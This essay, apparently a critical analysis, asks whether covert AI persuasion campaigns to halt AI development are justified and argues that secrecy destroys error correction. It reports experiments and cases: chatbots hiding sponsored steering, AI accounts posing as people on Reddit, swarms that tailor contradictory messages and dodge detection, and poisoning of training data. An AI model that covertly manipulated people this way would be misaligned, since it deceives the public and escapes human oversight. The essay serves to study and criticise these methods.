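# Covert persuasion to stop dangerous AI, and the loss of error correction if the persuader is wrong

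## The proposal to persuade the world to stop AI, and the objection from error

Some AI safety researchers expect that AI much more capable than humans will cause a catastrophe unless something stops its development. A few of them have asked whether AI could be used to stop it. One suggestion is that a capable AI that does what its operators ask would persuade the public or governments to adopt a halt, meaning any policy that stops or sharply slows the development of the most capable AI systems. The persuader is the person, organisation or AI system that runs the campaign and chooses its aim.

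One objection to the plan is that secrecy makes the persuader's errors or bad motives harder to catch. A persuader can misjudge the danger, back a policy that doesn't help, or want the halt for selfish reasons. Other people can notice and point out these problems in a public campaign, but they mostly can't in a secret one, so the problems go on shaping policy. The objection holds even if the AI works exactly as intended, because it would still carry out mistaken instructions.

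### Why anyone would want a pivotal act

The fear is about AGI (artificial general intelligence), an AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and the still stronger systems that might follow it. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long predicted that such systems will kill everyone, and he explains why in his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. Engineers do not write an AI's behaviour line by line. They write a fairly small program that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system talks like a person, and nobody decided much of what those numbers then do. Yudkowsky expects some of the methods that control today's systems to fail on far stronger ones. Engineers normally learn from such failures and try again, but a superhuman AI with the wrong goals might conceal them until it could win, and then nobody would be left to try again.

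Many experts reject this. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from over 30 countries and international bodies, describes wide disagreement about "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. According to a Lawfare discussion of the book that Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the book's central thesis remains unproven because it depends on three open questions.

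If the pessimists are right, one careful developer isn't enough, because a careless rival can build the catastrophic system a year later. A pivotal act is a single large action, usually by one actor, meant to end this danger. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, deliberately sets a high bar by requiring that the act make a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry compares AI development to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces, which stand for superintelligences, some good and some deadly. A card that slows the dealing by 1% changes nothing important. By this standard, a campaign that delayed dangerous AI by a few months would not count, but one that produced a lasting halt might.

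Yudkowsky's best-known example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips used to train large AI systems. He chose it partly to be frank about how drastic such an act would have to be. In a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022), he also considers a mild form of AI persuasion, in which GPT-4 gives scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He thinks this would be "cool" but would not stop a rival lab from destroying the world six months later. So on his view, an AI that merely argues well in public is too weak to be a pivotal act.

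### Where persuasion enters

Andrew Critch, a researcher who also believes that AGI could cause human extinction, listed the forcible options in an earlier 2022 essay. A lab with AGI might hack into its competitors and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or threaten them until they shut down. It might also use "social sabotage", Critch's term for auto-generated mass media campaigns that get competitors closed by legal means.

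This is on the list of forcible methods because Critch's definition covers any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or public communication norms. It counts even though nobody breaks into anything and the closure itself is lawful.

Some commenters on the essay also found persuasion attractive because it might not turn governments against its users. One asked what a team was supposed to do after melting the world's GPUs, when every government would be its enemy and could rebuild the chip factories. Another replied that a pivotal act need not anger governments, and gave AGI-driven propaganda as an example, though not as a very good or realistic suggestion. The first commenter was not convinced, and thought a propaganda campaign on that scale would amount to an AGI-powered world government.

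In a separate discussion, a commenter hoped that an AI acting on humanity's considered wishes might persuade the world to step back voluntarily, through superhumanly good persuasion that was neither deceptive nor "mind-control-y". The commenter called this a big ask and now prefers international agreements. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, an essay from the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about AI, develops the idea more fully. It objects to the GPU plan because people who don't understand why their chips burned will build new ones, so whoever burned them would have to suppress humanity indefinitely. The essay proposes instead that a superintelligence under reliable control should demonstrate its power without harming anyone, explain the danger and the available remedy, switch itself off, and leave people to choose.

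Critch's own alternative also leaves the choice with other people. He attacks the argument that AGI could kill everyone, that if the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will eventually build an unsafe one, and that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. Critch accepts the premises, except that he says the world, not the group, would be letting the projects continue. He rejects the conclusion because the group does not have to act alone. Before it has AGI, a company will probably develop other capabilities that neutral but influential outsiders had not believed possible. It can demonstrate these to the outsiders, who can then help to bring in regulation. He uses the term "pivotal process" for a change that several states and companies carry out in pieces. He thinks this is safer than a pivotal act, since a lab known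 to be planning to shut down all the others would frighten them into racing. His concern is mostly with fear and recklessness, but another advantage of his approach is that the outsiders can look at the evidence and decline.

The persuasive AI in these plans is no longer far-fetched. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues for about eight paid hours and could win cash. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to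 a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. The advantage seems to come from how much information the AI gave, since it disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and typing speeds.

Changing one person's rating in a paid study is much easier than changing a country's policy. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory, and they note that getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. Competing messages also weaken any single campaign. These are reasons to doubt that persuasion alone could bring about a halt, at least with present systems. They also give a persuader some incentive to hide, because a hidden campaign can appear to come from many separate people, and opponents do not organise against a campaign they have not noticed.

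### Open persuasion, covert persuasion and manipulation

In open persuasion, the persuader offers arguments and evidence and discloses their source and aim, so that others can examine and answer them. In covert persuasion, the persuader hides the source, aim or method from the people they are trying to influence. Manipulation, following Bengio and colleagues, is getting someone to believe or do something without their full awareness or understanding of how the influence works. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, in which honest and rational arguments lead people to beliefs they authentically endorse, but add that researchers dispute where the line between the two falls.

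Take a single message: the next generation of AI systems has a one-in-ten chance of escaping human control, so governments should halt its development.

- **Open persuasion.** A campaign group publishes the message under its own name, along with the reasoning behind the estimate. It states that an AI drafted the text and that it wants a treaty. An engineer who thinks the estimate is ten times too high knows where to send her objection.
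- **Covert persuasion.** An AI runs ten thousand accounts that post the same message and the same reasoning, in the voices of unconnected teachers and programmers. Every argument in the posts may be honest. Readers still take one persuader's opinion for a view that thousands of people reached separately.
- **Manipulation.** A chatbot raises the message with a user just after she mentions that her child is ill, because frightened parents agree more readily. She understands the message but has no idea why it came at that moment.

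The last example is also covert, since the chatbot conceals its method. Covert and manipulative influence often overlap, but Klenk (2024) argues in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that they are not the same. An estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies may manipulate buyers who know what the agent is doing, and much of what shapes our decisions is hidden but harmless. Klenk therefore rejects hiddenness as the test, along with tests based on bypassing someone's reason or intending to trick them. He proposes indifference instead: influence is manipulative when someone aims at an effect and does not choose the means in order to show people reasons. By this test the ten thousand accounts are probably manipulative even if every post is accurate, because the disguise is there to make the posts work and gives nobody a reason to believe them, though a persuader might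 dispute that.

The objection from error doesn't depend on settling the dispute. A television advert that plays on fear and names its sponsor may well be manipulative, but critics know whom to answer and what the sponsor wants. A secret campaign denies them that knowledge, even if its arguments are excellent.

### The argument in steps

Error correction is the process by which people notice, challenge and change a mistaken belief or policy. The objection says that covert persuasion damages it:

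1. The persuader may be wrong about the size of the risk, about which policy would reduce it, or about its own motives.
2. Errors of this kind come to light mainly through other people, who can see the claim, know its source and object.
3. Covert persuasion hides the claim's source, aim or method from those people.
4. So an error in a covert campaign tends to last until harm reveals it.
5. If nobody can reverse the policy by then, the error lasts for good.

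Premise 1 requires only that the persuader could be wrong, which is true even of sensible, well-meaning people. Experts disagree about whether extinction is plausible, so they cannot all have judged the evidence well, and none of them can tell from feeling certain which side is wrong.

Premise 2 has a long history, with John Stuart Mill as its best-known defender, and the debate about pivotal acts offers some small examples. To illustrate a pivotal process, Critch imagined a worldwide network of devices that would disable rogue AI with electromagnetic pulses. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would control it and what would happen to countries that refused monitoring. Another reader thought that non-nuclear pulse devices still rely on explosive warheads, in which case a false alarm would mean launching a missile, perhaps into another country. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* describes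 a case in which a proposal was later changed. Supporters of a national ban on new data centres asked Yudkowsky for his opinion, and he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added limits on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. Yudkowsky claims only that his words may have had some influence, but he could criticise the proposal only because he knew about it.

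A very capable AI might privately find some of its operators' mistakes, but it would not be a reliable substitute for public criticism, even if it were a better critic than the public. The operators decide which questions to ask it and whether to act on the answers, and an operator with a self-serving motive is badly placed to do either. They also need a way to tell a correct answer from a convincing one. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that the systems' answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often.

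Step 5 matters more for a pivotal act than for ordinary lobbying. If a subsidy is misguided, a new government can repeal it after the next election. But a pivotal act ends the danger only if it lasts, so a persuader who aims at one will look for a halt that later governments find hard to undo. If the halt is a mistake, it will be just as hard to undo.

The objection from error differs from the more familiar complaint that manipulation wrongs its target. Many ethicists, as Bengio and colleagues note, regard manipulation as harmful in itself because it takes away people's control over their own behaviour. A persuader who judges acts only by their results can accept this and still go ahead, since deceiving a few hundred million voters matters little compared with the survival of humanity. The same persuader cannot dismiss the objection from error this way, because it concerns results. Covert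 persuasion makes mistakes last longer, and the persuader may be making one. Even somebody with no scruples about deception has to weigh that risk before knowing whether the campaign rests on a mistake.

Those who favour acting alone reply that the world may not have time for open argument. They point out that years of public alarm have not produced a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. If catastrophe could arrive before ordinary public decision-making finishes, they would rather risk a mistake that nobody can correct than wait.

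## How open argument finds mistakes

How much a persuader gives up by not waiting for public argument depends on what public argument does to mistaken beliefs. Mill considers how far people may trust a belief once they have faced objections to it. The blogger Scott Alexander asks whether arguing tends to favour whoever is right. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, proved that a group of mediocre judges can judge very well if each decides independently. Critics have found problems with all three accounts, and Alexander has criticised his own.

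### Objections and the right to be confident

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argues against censorship. He says that someone who silences an opinion because he is sure it is false assumes his own infallibility, because he treats his certainty as absolute certainty. Mill observes that everyone admits to being fallible, but few people take precautions against it or suspect that a belief they feel sure of might be one of their mistakes.

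Mill sets out an obvious reply, which is that governments routinely act on uncertain opinions. They have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, but nobody concludes that they should never tax or go to war. If they have thought carefully and are sure that an opinion is dangerous, it would be cowardly not to suppress it. A persuader who is frightened of AI could similarly say that they might be wrong but have to act on their best judgment.

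Mill answers that presuming an opinion is true because people have had every chance to refute it and have failed is very different from assuming it is true in order to deny them that chance. For Mill, the freedom to contradict an opinion is what justifies acting on it, so the persuader can act without being certain as long as others have that freedom. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, with equal confidence. One has published the reasoning and answered the critics, while the other has shown it only to colleagues who already agreed. On Mill's view, only the one who published has good grounds for that confidence.

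He applies this even to beliefs that seem beyond doubt. The Catholic Church of his day would not declare anyone a saint until it had heard a devil's advocate. People could not be as sure of Newton's physics as they are, Mill says, if the law forbade anyone to question it. (Einstein did question it, and by 1915 he had a better theory of gravity.)

A persuader might also argue that the public needs to fear AI whatever the exact odds are, so the belief is too important to leave open to challenge. Mill answered this argument when others used it to defend religion and morals. He thought that people who make it still assume they are infallible, but about the belief's usefulness, which is as open to dispute as its truth. Sincerity doesn't protect a persuader much from error either, since Mill thinks the court that condemned Socrates honestly believed him guilty.

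Mill argued that people correct their mistakes through discussion and experience together, because they have to discuss what an experience means before they can learn from it. With AI, people can learn unusually little from experience, so they have to rely almost entirely on discussion. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to learn that the warnings were right, and a successful halt would not show whether there would have been a catastrophe without it.

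This shows who has earned some confidence, but not that the better argument usually wins, since the public might ignore a good objection or fall for a bad one. Mill does think that wrong opinions gradually give way to argument, because he thinks nothing else could explain why people's opinions are more rational than not. That is fairly thin evidence for an empirical claim.

### Methods that work better for the truth

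The truth advantage of a method of persuasion is how much better it works for true claims than for false ones. Scott Alexander discusses this idea in his 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, where he calls a method a symmetric weapon if it serves the good side and the bad side equally well. Violence is symmetric because bad people can punch as hard as good people. Rhetoric is also symmetric, since both Martin Luther King and Hitler moved people with emotional appeals.

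Alexander calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because, under good conditions, the people who are right can find stronger evidence and cite more experts. Without asymmetric weapons, he writes, "the best you can hope for is to win by coincidence." He was replying in part to a journalist who feared that facts no longer persuaded people and hoped that better storytelling might help. But a health agency can film a moving story about a smoker who got lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film one about a man whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, both films will convince people.

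A little arithmetic makes this more exact. Suppose that a method wins people over with probability *a* when the claim is true and probability *b* when it is false. After a win, the odds that the claim is true are the earlier odds multiplied by *a*/*b*. Start from even odds, and suppose that debate succeeds for 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A win then raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 60%. Now take a campaign so skilful that it succeeds 95% of the time whatever it is claiming. After it wins, the probability is still 50%. Making the campaign more persuasive does nothing for the truth unless it changes the ratio. (Researchers have begun to measure that ratio for AI persuaders.)

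Alexander illustrates the difference with a parable. Sally is a psychiatrist whose patient believes that he is the psychiatrist and she is the patient. She would like to commit him, but he is an important politician and might manage to commit her instead. So she suggests that they both take the medication, and he agrees because he thinks it will cure her. Alexander writes that the patient recovers half the time and Sally recovers the other half.

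Suppose Sally and another person each think the other is deluded. Sally might be the deluded one, and she would feel just as sure as she does now. Both can accept a medication that cures whoever is ill, without first agreeing on who that is. Committing someone by force works for whoever has more power, which would be a disaster if that were Sally and she were the one who is ill. A persuader who is certain about AI risk could likewise be wrong and feel just as sure.

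Alexander accepts symmetric weapons in some cases. If he stumbled across Stalin and happened to have a gun, he would shoot, even though Stalin might as easily have had the gun. He also thinks people should use symmetric weapons when the other side is using them, though not as a long-term solution. The Stalin example works because there is so little doubt about who the bad guy is. Experts disagree about extinction from AI, and there is far more doubt about it, so the example doesn't help a persuader justify a single decisive campaign.

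Debate has its advantage only under conditions that real arguments seldom meet. Alexander's minimum conditions are that two people have willingly chosen to talk, respect each other, stick to the subject and have no audience keeping score. He gives a successful example. The researchers Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler had found that correcting people's misconceptions could make them hold those misconceptions more strongly. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tried to replicate this and found the opposite. Instead of fighting in public, the four designed a larger study together and all checked the results. They found that fact-checking mostly didn't backfire, and they publicised the finding jointly. This collaboration depended on Nyhan and Reifler sharing their methods.

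Even a small advantage for the truth can add up across many people. Alexander compares a human mind to a delicate instrument in a hurricane, where it does only slightly better than chance. But a thousand trustworthy people in different parts of the storm can average their readings, and the errors caused by the gusts cancel out.

### Adding up separate judgments

Condorcet had proved a version of this in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a group that decides a yes-or-no question by majority vote, where one answer is correct. Suppose that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that the members are independent, meaning that one person's being right makes nobody else more or less likely to be right. Then a larger group is more likely to reach the correct answer, and as the group grows without limit its chance of being right approaches 100%. (The sizes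 should be odd, to avoid ties.)

Take three judges who are each right 55% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.166. Exactly two are right with probability 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.136, for each of the three possible pairs, which makes 0.408. So the majority is right about 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than any one judge. For 101 judges we add up the chances that exactly 51 are right, exactly 52, and so on:

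P(majority right) = Σ C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k), for k from 51 to 101, ≈ 0.84

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k judges are right. A group of 101 judges who are each barely better than a coin toss gets the answer right about 84% of the time, and a group of 1,001 does so 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that all 101 judges follow one persuader, who is right 70% of the time. Each judge's accuracy rises from 55% to 70%, but the judges are now all right together or all wrong together, so the majority's accuracy falls from 84% to 70%. The philosopher David Estlund (1994) discusses the same case with two voters in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*. In his example, once you know that one faithful follower is right, you know that the other is too, so their votes are no longer independent.

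The persuader doesn't need all 101. Suppose that some judges copy the persuader and the others go on judging for themselves, right 55% of the time:

| Judges who copy the persuader | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 30 | 70% |
| 101 | 70% |

With thirty followers, the persuader practically decides the outcome. The other 71 judges favour the right answer by about 39 to 32 on average, so when the persuader is wrong, the thirty followers easily outweigh that margin of seven.

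Estlund's main point is that leaders don't always do this damage. In his example, a leader is right 80% of the time, and each of two voters agrees with the leader 60% of the time and is also right 60% of the time. In a comparison case where they defer to the leader less, each is right only 55% of the time. Yet even with the extra deference, one voter's being right makes the other no more likely to be right. If 101 judges could all go from 55% to 60% while staying independent, their majority would be right about 98% of the time, compared with 80% if they all simply followed the leader. So a persuader can, in principle, greatly improve a crowd's judgment. But the example depends on carefully chosen numbers. When the leader is right, the two voters are right together less often than they would be if they chose separately. An ordinary campaign sends everyone the same message, which pushes them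 toward being right or wrong together.

Under the theorem, a crowd can still do worse than an expert. If the 101 judges are each right 52% of the time, their majority is right only about 66% of the time, and following the 70% persuader would be an improvement. If they are each right 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and enlarging the group to 1,001 cuts that to less than 0.1%. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters do worse than chance on many questions because their mistakes lean in the same direction. A persuader who believes that the public is at 45% on AI risk has a reason to overrule it. But the persuader's own 70% is also an estimate, made by someone with an interest in it. In later work, which Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann summarise in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Estlund accepts that some people judge better than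 others but still opposes giving them the decision, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt.

With millions of voters, the theorem would make democracies almost infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann trace this absurd conclusion to the independence assumption. Voters who never speak to each other still read the same newspapers and rely on the same experts, so evidence that misleads one of them tends to mislead the rest. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, "the group cannot beat the facts." Suppose each judge is right 58% of the time on the 80% of questions where the evidence is helpful, and 42% of the time on the 20% where it is misleading. The average judge is still right about 55% of the time, but the majority of 101 judges is right about 77% of the time instead of 84%, and adding more judges can't raise that above 80%.

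Argument gives each person evidence that others had, but it also makes their opinions more alike, which seems to be a problem for Mill if independence is so valuable. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model both effects and find that discussion before a vote usually helps. Without discussion, voters overcount widespread evidence, because a fact that everyone has read influences every vote. They also give no extra weight to people who know more, and they miss conclusions that depend on combining several people's evidence. Discussion can reduce all three problems. In four kinds of case in the model, it makes the majority's decision worse, always by increasing the overcounting.

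Some experimental support comes from an event in Buenos Aires, described in Equality by Lot's *How can we improve democracy?* (2017). Researchers asked a crowd of almost 10,000 people questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants answered privately and then talked in groups of five. According to the researchers, small discussion groups can greatly improve on the ordinary wisdom of the crowd. This is encouraging, although the participants had no money or careers at stake in the answers.

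### Dissent after the decision

Condorcet's model ends with a single vote. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks this misses much of what makes democracies good at solving problems. She prefers a model from John Dewey, in which a policy is an experiment. People with different experiences discuss the policy, vote on it, live with the results, and complain about problems. Governments learn from elections and protests when a policy is hurting someone or isn't working.

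Her case study is community forestry groups in South Asia that managed forests worse because they suppressed women's participation. Women there gather much of the firewood and fodder, so a committee that doesn't hear from them misses much of what is known about the forest. Amartya Sen's work on famine is a more famous example of the same idea.

Even when the jury theorem implies that a majority is likely to choose badly, feedback can let the majority discover its mistake and choose again. How much this helps with AI depends on the mistake. People who live under a badly designed halt can report that it is delaying a medical project or that the dangerous work has moved abroad. They can't report that the original danger was imaginary, and nobody can complain after an extinction. So dissent after the fact is a good check on the harms and design of a halt, a poor check on the risk estimate behind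 it, and no check on having waited too long. A persuader who fears waiting too long can fairly point this out.

### When debate leads people astray

LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, a reference page on Alexander's idea, includes a warning from another blogger, Davis Kingsley, that some methods favour the side that is wrong. Television advertising, for instance, favours whoever has more money, and a slow, tedious process favours whoever has more free time, neither of which has much to do with the truth. A campaign can even mislead with accurate statements. Tobacco companies paid for sound research into other causes of smoking-related diseases, which drew people's attention to those causes.

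Two years after his first essay, Alexander took the worry further in Slate Star Codex's *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019). A little more debate doesn't always bring people closer to the truth, he argues, even supposing that debate with unlimited time and intelligence would reach it. At fifteen he thought that minimum wages obviously helped the poor. At twenty, having learned some economics, he thought that they obviously hurt the poor, and at twenty-five, having read some studies, he changed his mind back. At thirty he knew of a review of 64 studies that found no harm and another of more than 100 that found a lot, and he was hopelessly confused. He calls a question an epistemic trap if the easy arguments mostly point one way and the hard ones point the other, so that well-meaning people get more wrong as they study it, at least for a while.

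Societies can fall into them too. Alexander thinks the United States should pay members of Congress and cabinet secretaries $1 million a year. By his estimate, this would cost about $2 per person and pay for itself if it made their decisions even slightly better. He also thinks he would lose the argument badly on television, where an opponent needs only five seconds to ask why he wants to give money to millionaires. In a poll he cites, only 9% of Americans wanted to raise congressional pay. He suspects that pay has stayed this high partly because the subject rarely comes up.

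His larger example is socialism in Britain around 1900. The intellectuals of the time largely favoured it, and the more economics people knew, he says, the more likely they were to be socialists. The best arguments against central planning were still a quarter of a century away. Plenty of poor and middle-class people opposed socialism anyway, for reasons like king, country and God that would have lost any debate, and Alexander thinks that they turned out to be right. (Readers who are communists, he says, should think of another example.)

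If he is right, this is a serious problem for simply trusting argument to find mistakes, because people avoided this one by refusing to go along with the better-argued side. It is a worse problem for the covert persuader. The people who were wrong were the clever, well-read ones who had thought hardest about the question, and a small group planning a secret campaign to stop AI is likely to consist of such people. If the intellectuals of 1900 had had a machine that could persuade everyone else, they might well have used it. Stubbornness keeps people from accepting false ideas as well as true ones, and any sufficiently good persuader, open or covert, would overcome it.

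AI risk may itself be an epistemic trap. Someone who expects catastrophe can argue that the public will settle on the wrong side because "just unplug it" takes two seconds to say and an hour to answer. A sceptic can argue that everybody already knows a story about machines that turn on their makers, while the reasons to doubt it are dull and technical. Both can explain why open debate won't vindicate them, but neither explanation is evidence about who is right.

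Alexander suggests modest remedies: trying ideas on a small scale before a large one, letting different places try different policies, and being gentler with unpopular opinions, since some good ones need time before anyone can defend them properly. For example, astronomers tolerated the theory that the earth goes round the sun while it still explained less than its rival. These remedies all take time, which the pessimists say we don't have.

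Alexander had admitted as much in the 2017 essay. He says real debate works "glacially slowly", wins only partial victories, and reaches only people who will argue in good faith and can follow the issues. He calls it "too slow and uncertain for a world that needs more wisdom now". He tells the impatient that pelting people with speeches and documentaries will work in the short term but leave them back where they started in the long term. That is a good answer to anyone who expects a long term, but not to a persuader who thinks that AI will kill everyone within five years.

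## What covert persuasion does to those checks

A persuader with that fear may skip the debate and campaign in secret, which weakens every check described so far. Mill's critics have to know what someone is claiming, and Condorcet's judges have to reach their verdicts separately. Debate favours the truth only if listeners can tell good evidence from bad, and voters can reverse a mistake only if they discover it. Experiments with persuasive AI give some idea of how much secrecy damages each check, although most of them concern conspiracy theories, book choices or ordinary political issues, not whether to halt AI.

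### A claim that nobody knows to contest

The best-documented real case took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,500 AI-written comments there between November 2024 and March 2025, from 34 accounts that appeared to belong to people. According to Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), language models drafted sixteen replies to each post the team answered, and another model picked the most persuasive. For some comments, a model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The account then posted the chosen reply after a random delay.

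The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, as "part of a disclosure step", according to a news report by Ho (2025). The moderators told the members on 26 April. The concealment was imperfect, as Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. But a blocked account doesn't show members who ran it or why.

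Members could argue with any single comment but not with the campaign, because they didn't know there was one. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Few people would question whether someone who says she is a trauma counsellor is a real person.

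Members objected quickly once they knew. One moderator pointed to Reddit's rule against misleading impersonation, and said the moderators were happy to help researchers, especially those who approached them beforehand. The Zurich team argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. A persuader trying to prevent human extinction could give the same two reasons, with far higher stakes. The Zurich team at least planned to disclose what it had done, whereas a persuader who wants a lasting halt has little reason to do so.

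A persuader can also hide only its aim. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 Americans who often read e-books choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used a search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, about what chance would give. The share was 61.2% when a chatbot had instructions to push those books, and 40.7% when it also had instructions to hide that it was pushing them.

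Hiding its steering reduced the chatbot's success by a third, but only 14.6% of people who talked to the secretive chatbot reported any bias. The researchers asked those who did which books it had promoted, and calculated what share of the books they named were sponsored. The average was 9.5%, counting everyone who had noticed nothing as zero.

Checking the chatbots' facts wouldn't have helped much, since they seldom lied outright about the books. The tactics most closely associated with people choosing the sponsored book were adding caveats about the other books and describing them flatly. Someone who examined only the praise for the sponsored book would miss both tactics. An AI campaigning for a halt could likewise describe the halt warmly and at length, then cover mandatory safety testing in one dull sentence.

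Being wrong about a book doesn't matter much, and these readers had little reason to be suspicious. Journalists and political opponents would examine a national campaign much more closely, so the 9.5% applies to ordinary users, not investigators.

### Messages that nobody can compare

Opponents can get hold of a campaign leaflet and answer it, but they can't do that with a private conversation, even if the user knows she is talking to a campaign's AI. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that a language model can also give each user an entirely different story about the same topic.

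Suppose an AI campaigning for a halt tells a nurse that the halt would last until scientists solve the safety problem, which could take fifty years. It tells an investor that the halt would probably be over in two. Either claim might pass for an honest guess. Only the AI has seen both conversations, so nobody else can notice the contradiction.

Outsiders could learn how the Reddit comments tried to persuade people only because they had the texts. The comments were public, and Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of them. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the archived comments and checked samples by hand. About two-thirds of the comments mentioned the other person's identity or claimed one for the writer. About 65% appealed to first-hand experience, which an AI doesn't have.

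Private chats leave them no such archive, and even honest operators have reasons not to provide one. Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with elite debaters, published 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts. Transcripts often contain personal data, and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

Tailored messages may also spoil later discussions. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect networks of AI agents to fit misleading information to each community's language, culture and emotions, until the communities no longer share a picture of the world. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, discussion helps a group partly because its members combine their separate evidence. If a persuader has given each member a different version of events, discussion may just convince them that the others are lying.

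### One judgment in many voices

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate toward shared goals while varying their tone, and adapt to responses with little human supervision. A persuader who wants to save the world may not be malicious, but the accounts would work the same way. They could push one message in many unrelated communities and like each other's posts, so that it seemed to have support from all sides. People adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, often more than to evidence. Platforms usually catch fake networks because the accounts behave too much alike, but AI agents can vary their slang, pictures and posting times.

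Condorcet's theorem gives a way to calculate how badly this could mislead someone. Suppose that 60 people out of 101 favour a halt and 41 oppose it, and that each is right 55% of the time, independently. To see how strongly this supports a halt, divide the chance of such a result if a halt is right by the chance of it if a halt is wrong:

(0.55 / 0.45)^(60 − 41) ≈ 45

An observer who started at even odds should now be about 98% sure that a halt is right.

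But suppose that 30 of the 60 supporters got their opinion from one covert persuader, who is right 70% of the time. The remaining 71 people split 30 to 41, against a halt. Their judgments count as before, while the thirty followers together count as a single judgment, the persuader's:

(0.55 / 0.45)^(30 − 41) × (0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.26

The observer should now be only about 20% sure. The same show of hands is strong evidence for a halt or fairly good evidence against one, depending on something only the persuader knows. If the campaign had been open, the observer could at least have asked how many of the sixty got their opinion from it.

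The persuader can also mistake the agreement for independent support. Supporters repeat the message to their friends, and a poll can't separate people whom the campaign reached second-hand from people who thought the question through. Schroeder and colleagues describe a slower route, in which a swarm's posts can enter the web text that AI companies use to train new models and shape what those models produce. Analysts suspect that the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes mainly for this purpose, since it duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that few humans visit. A persuader who asked a later model to check the case for a halt might get the campaign's own arguments back.

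It is uncertain how much an AI swarm could achieve. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a covert campaign on Twitter. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI would make such a campaign far cheaper and more adaptable, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) notes that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

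### Winning with true and false claims alike

Copied opinions would do less harm if AI persuaded people mainly of true things. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), using four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, typically for five to ten minutes, with a chatbot instructed to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. In three of the experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. Automated fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false, so a chatbot that argued against them was usually arguing for the truth.

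| Chatbot | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

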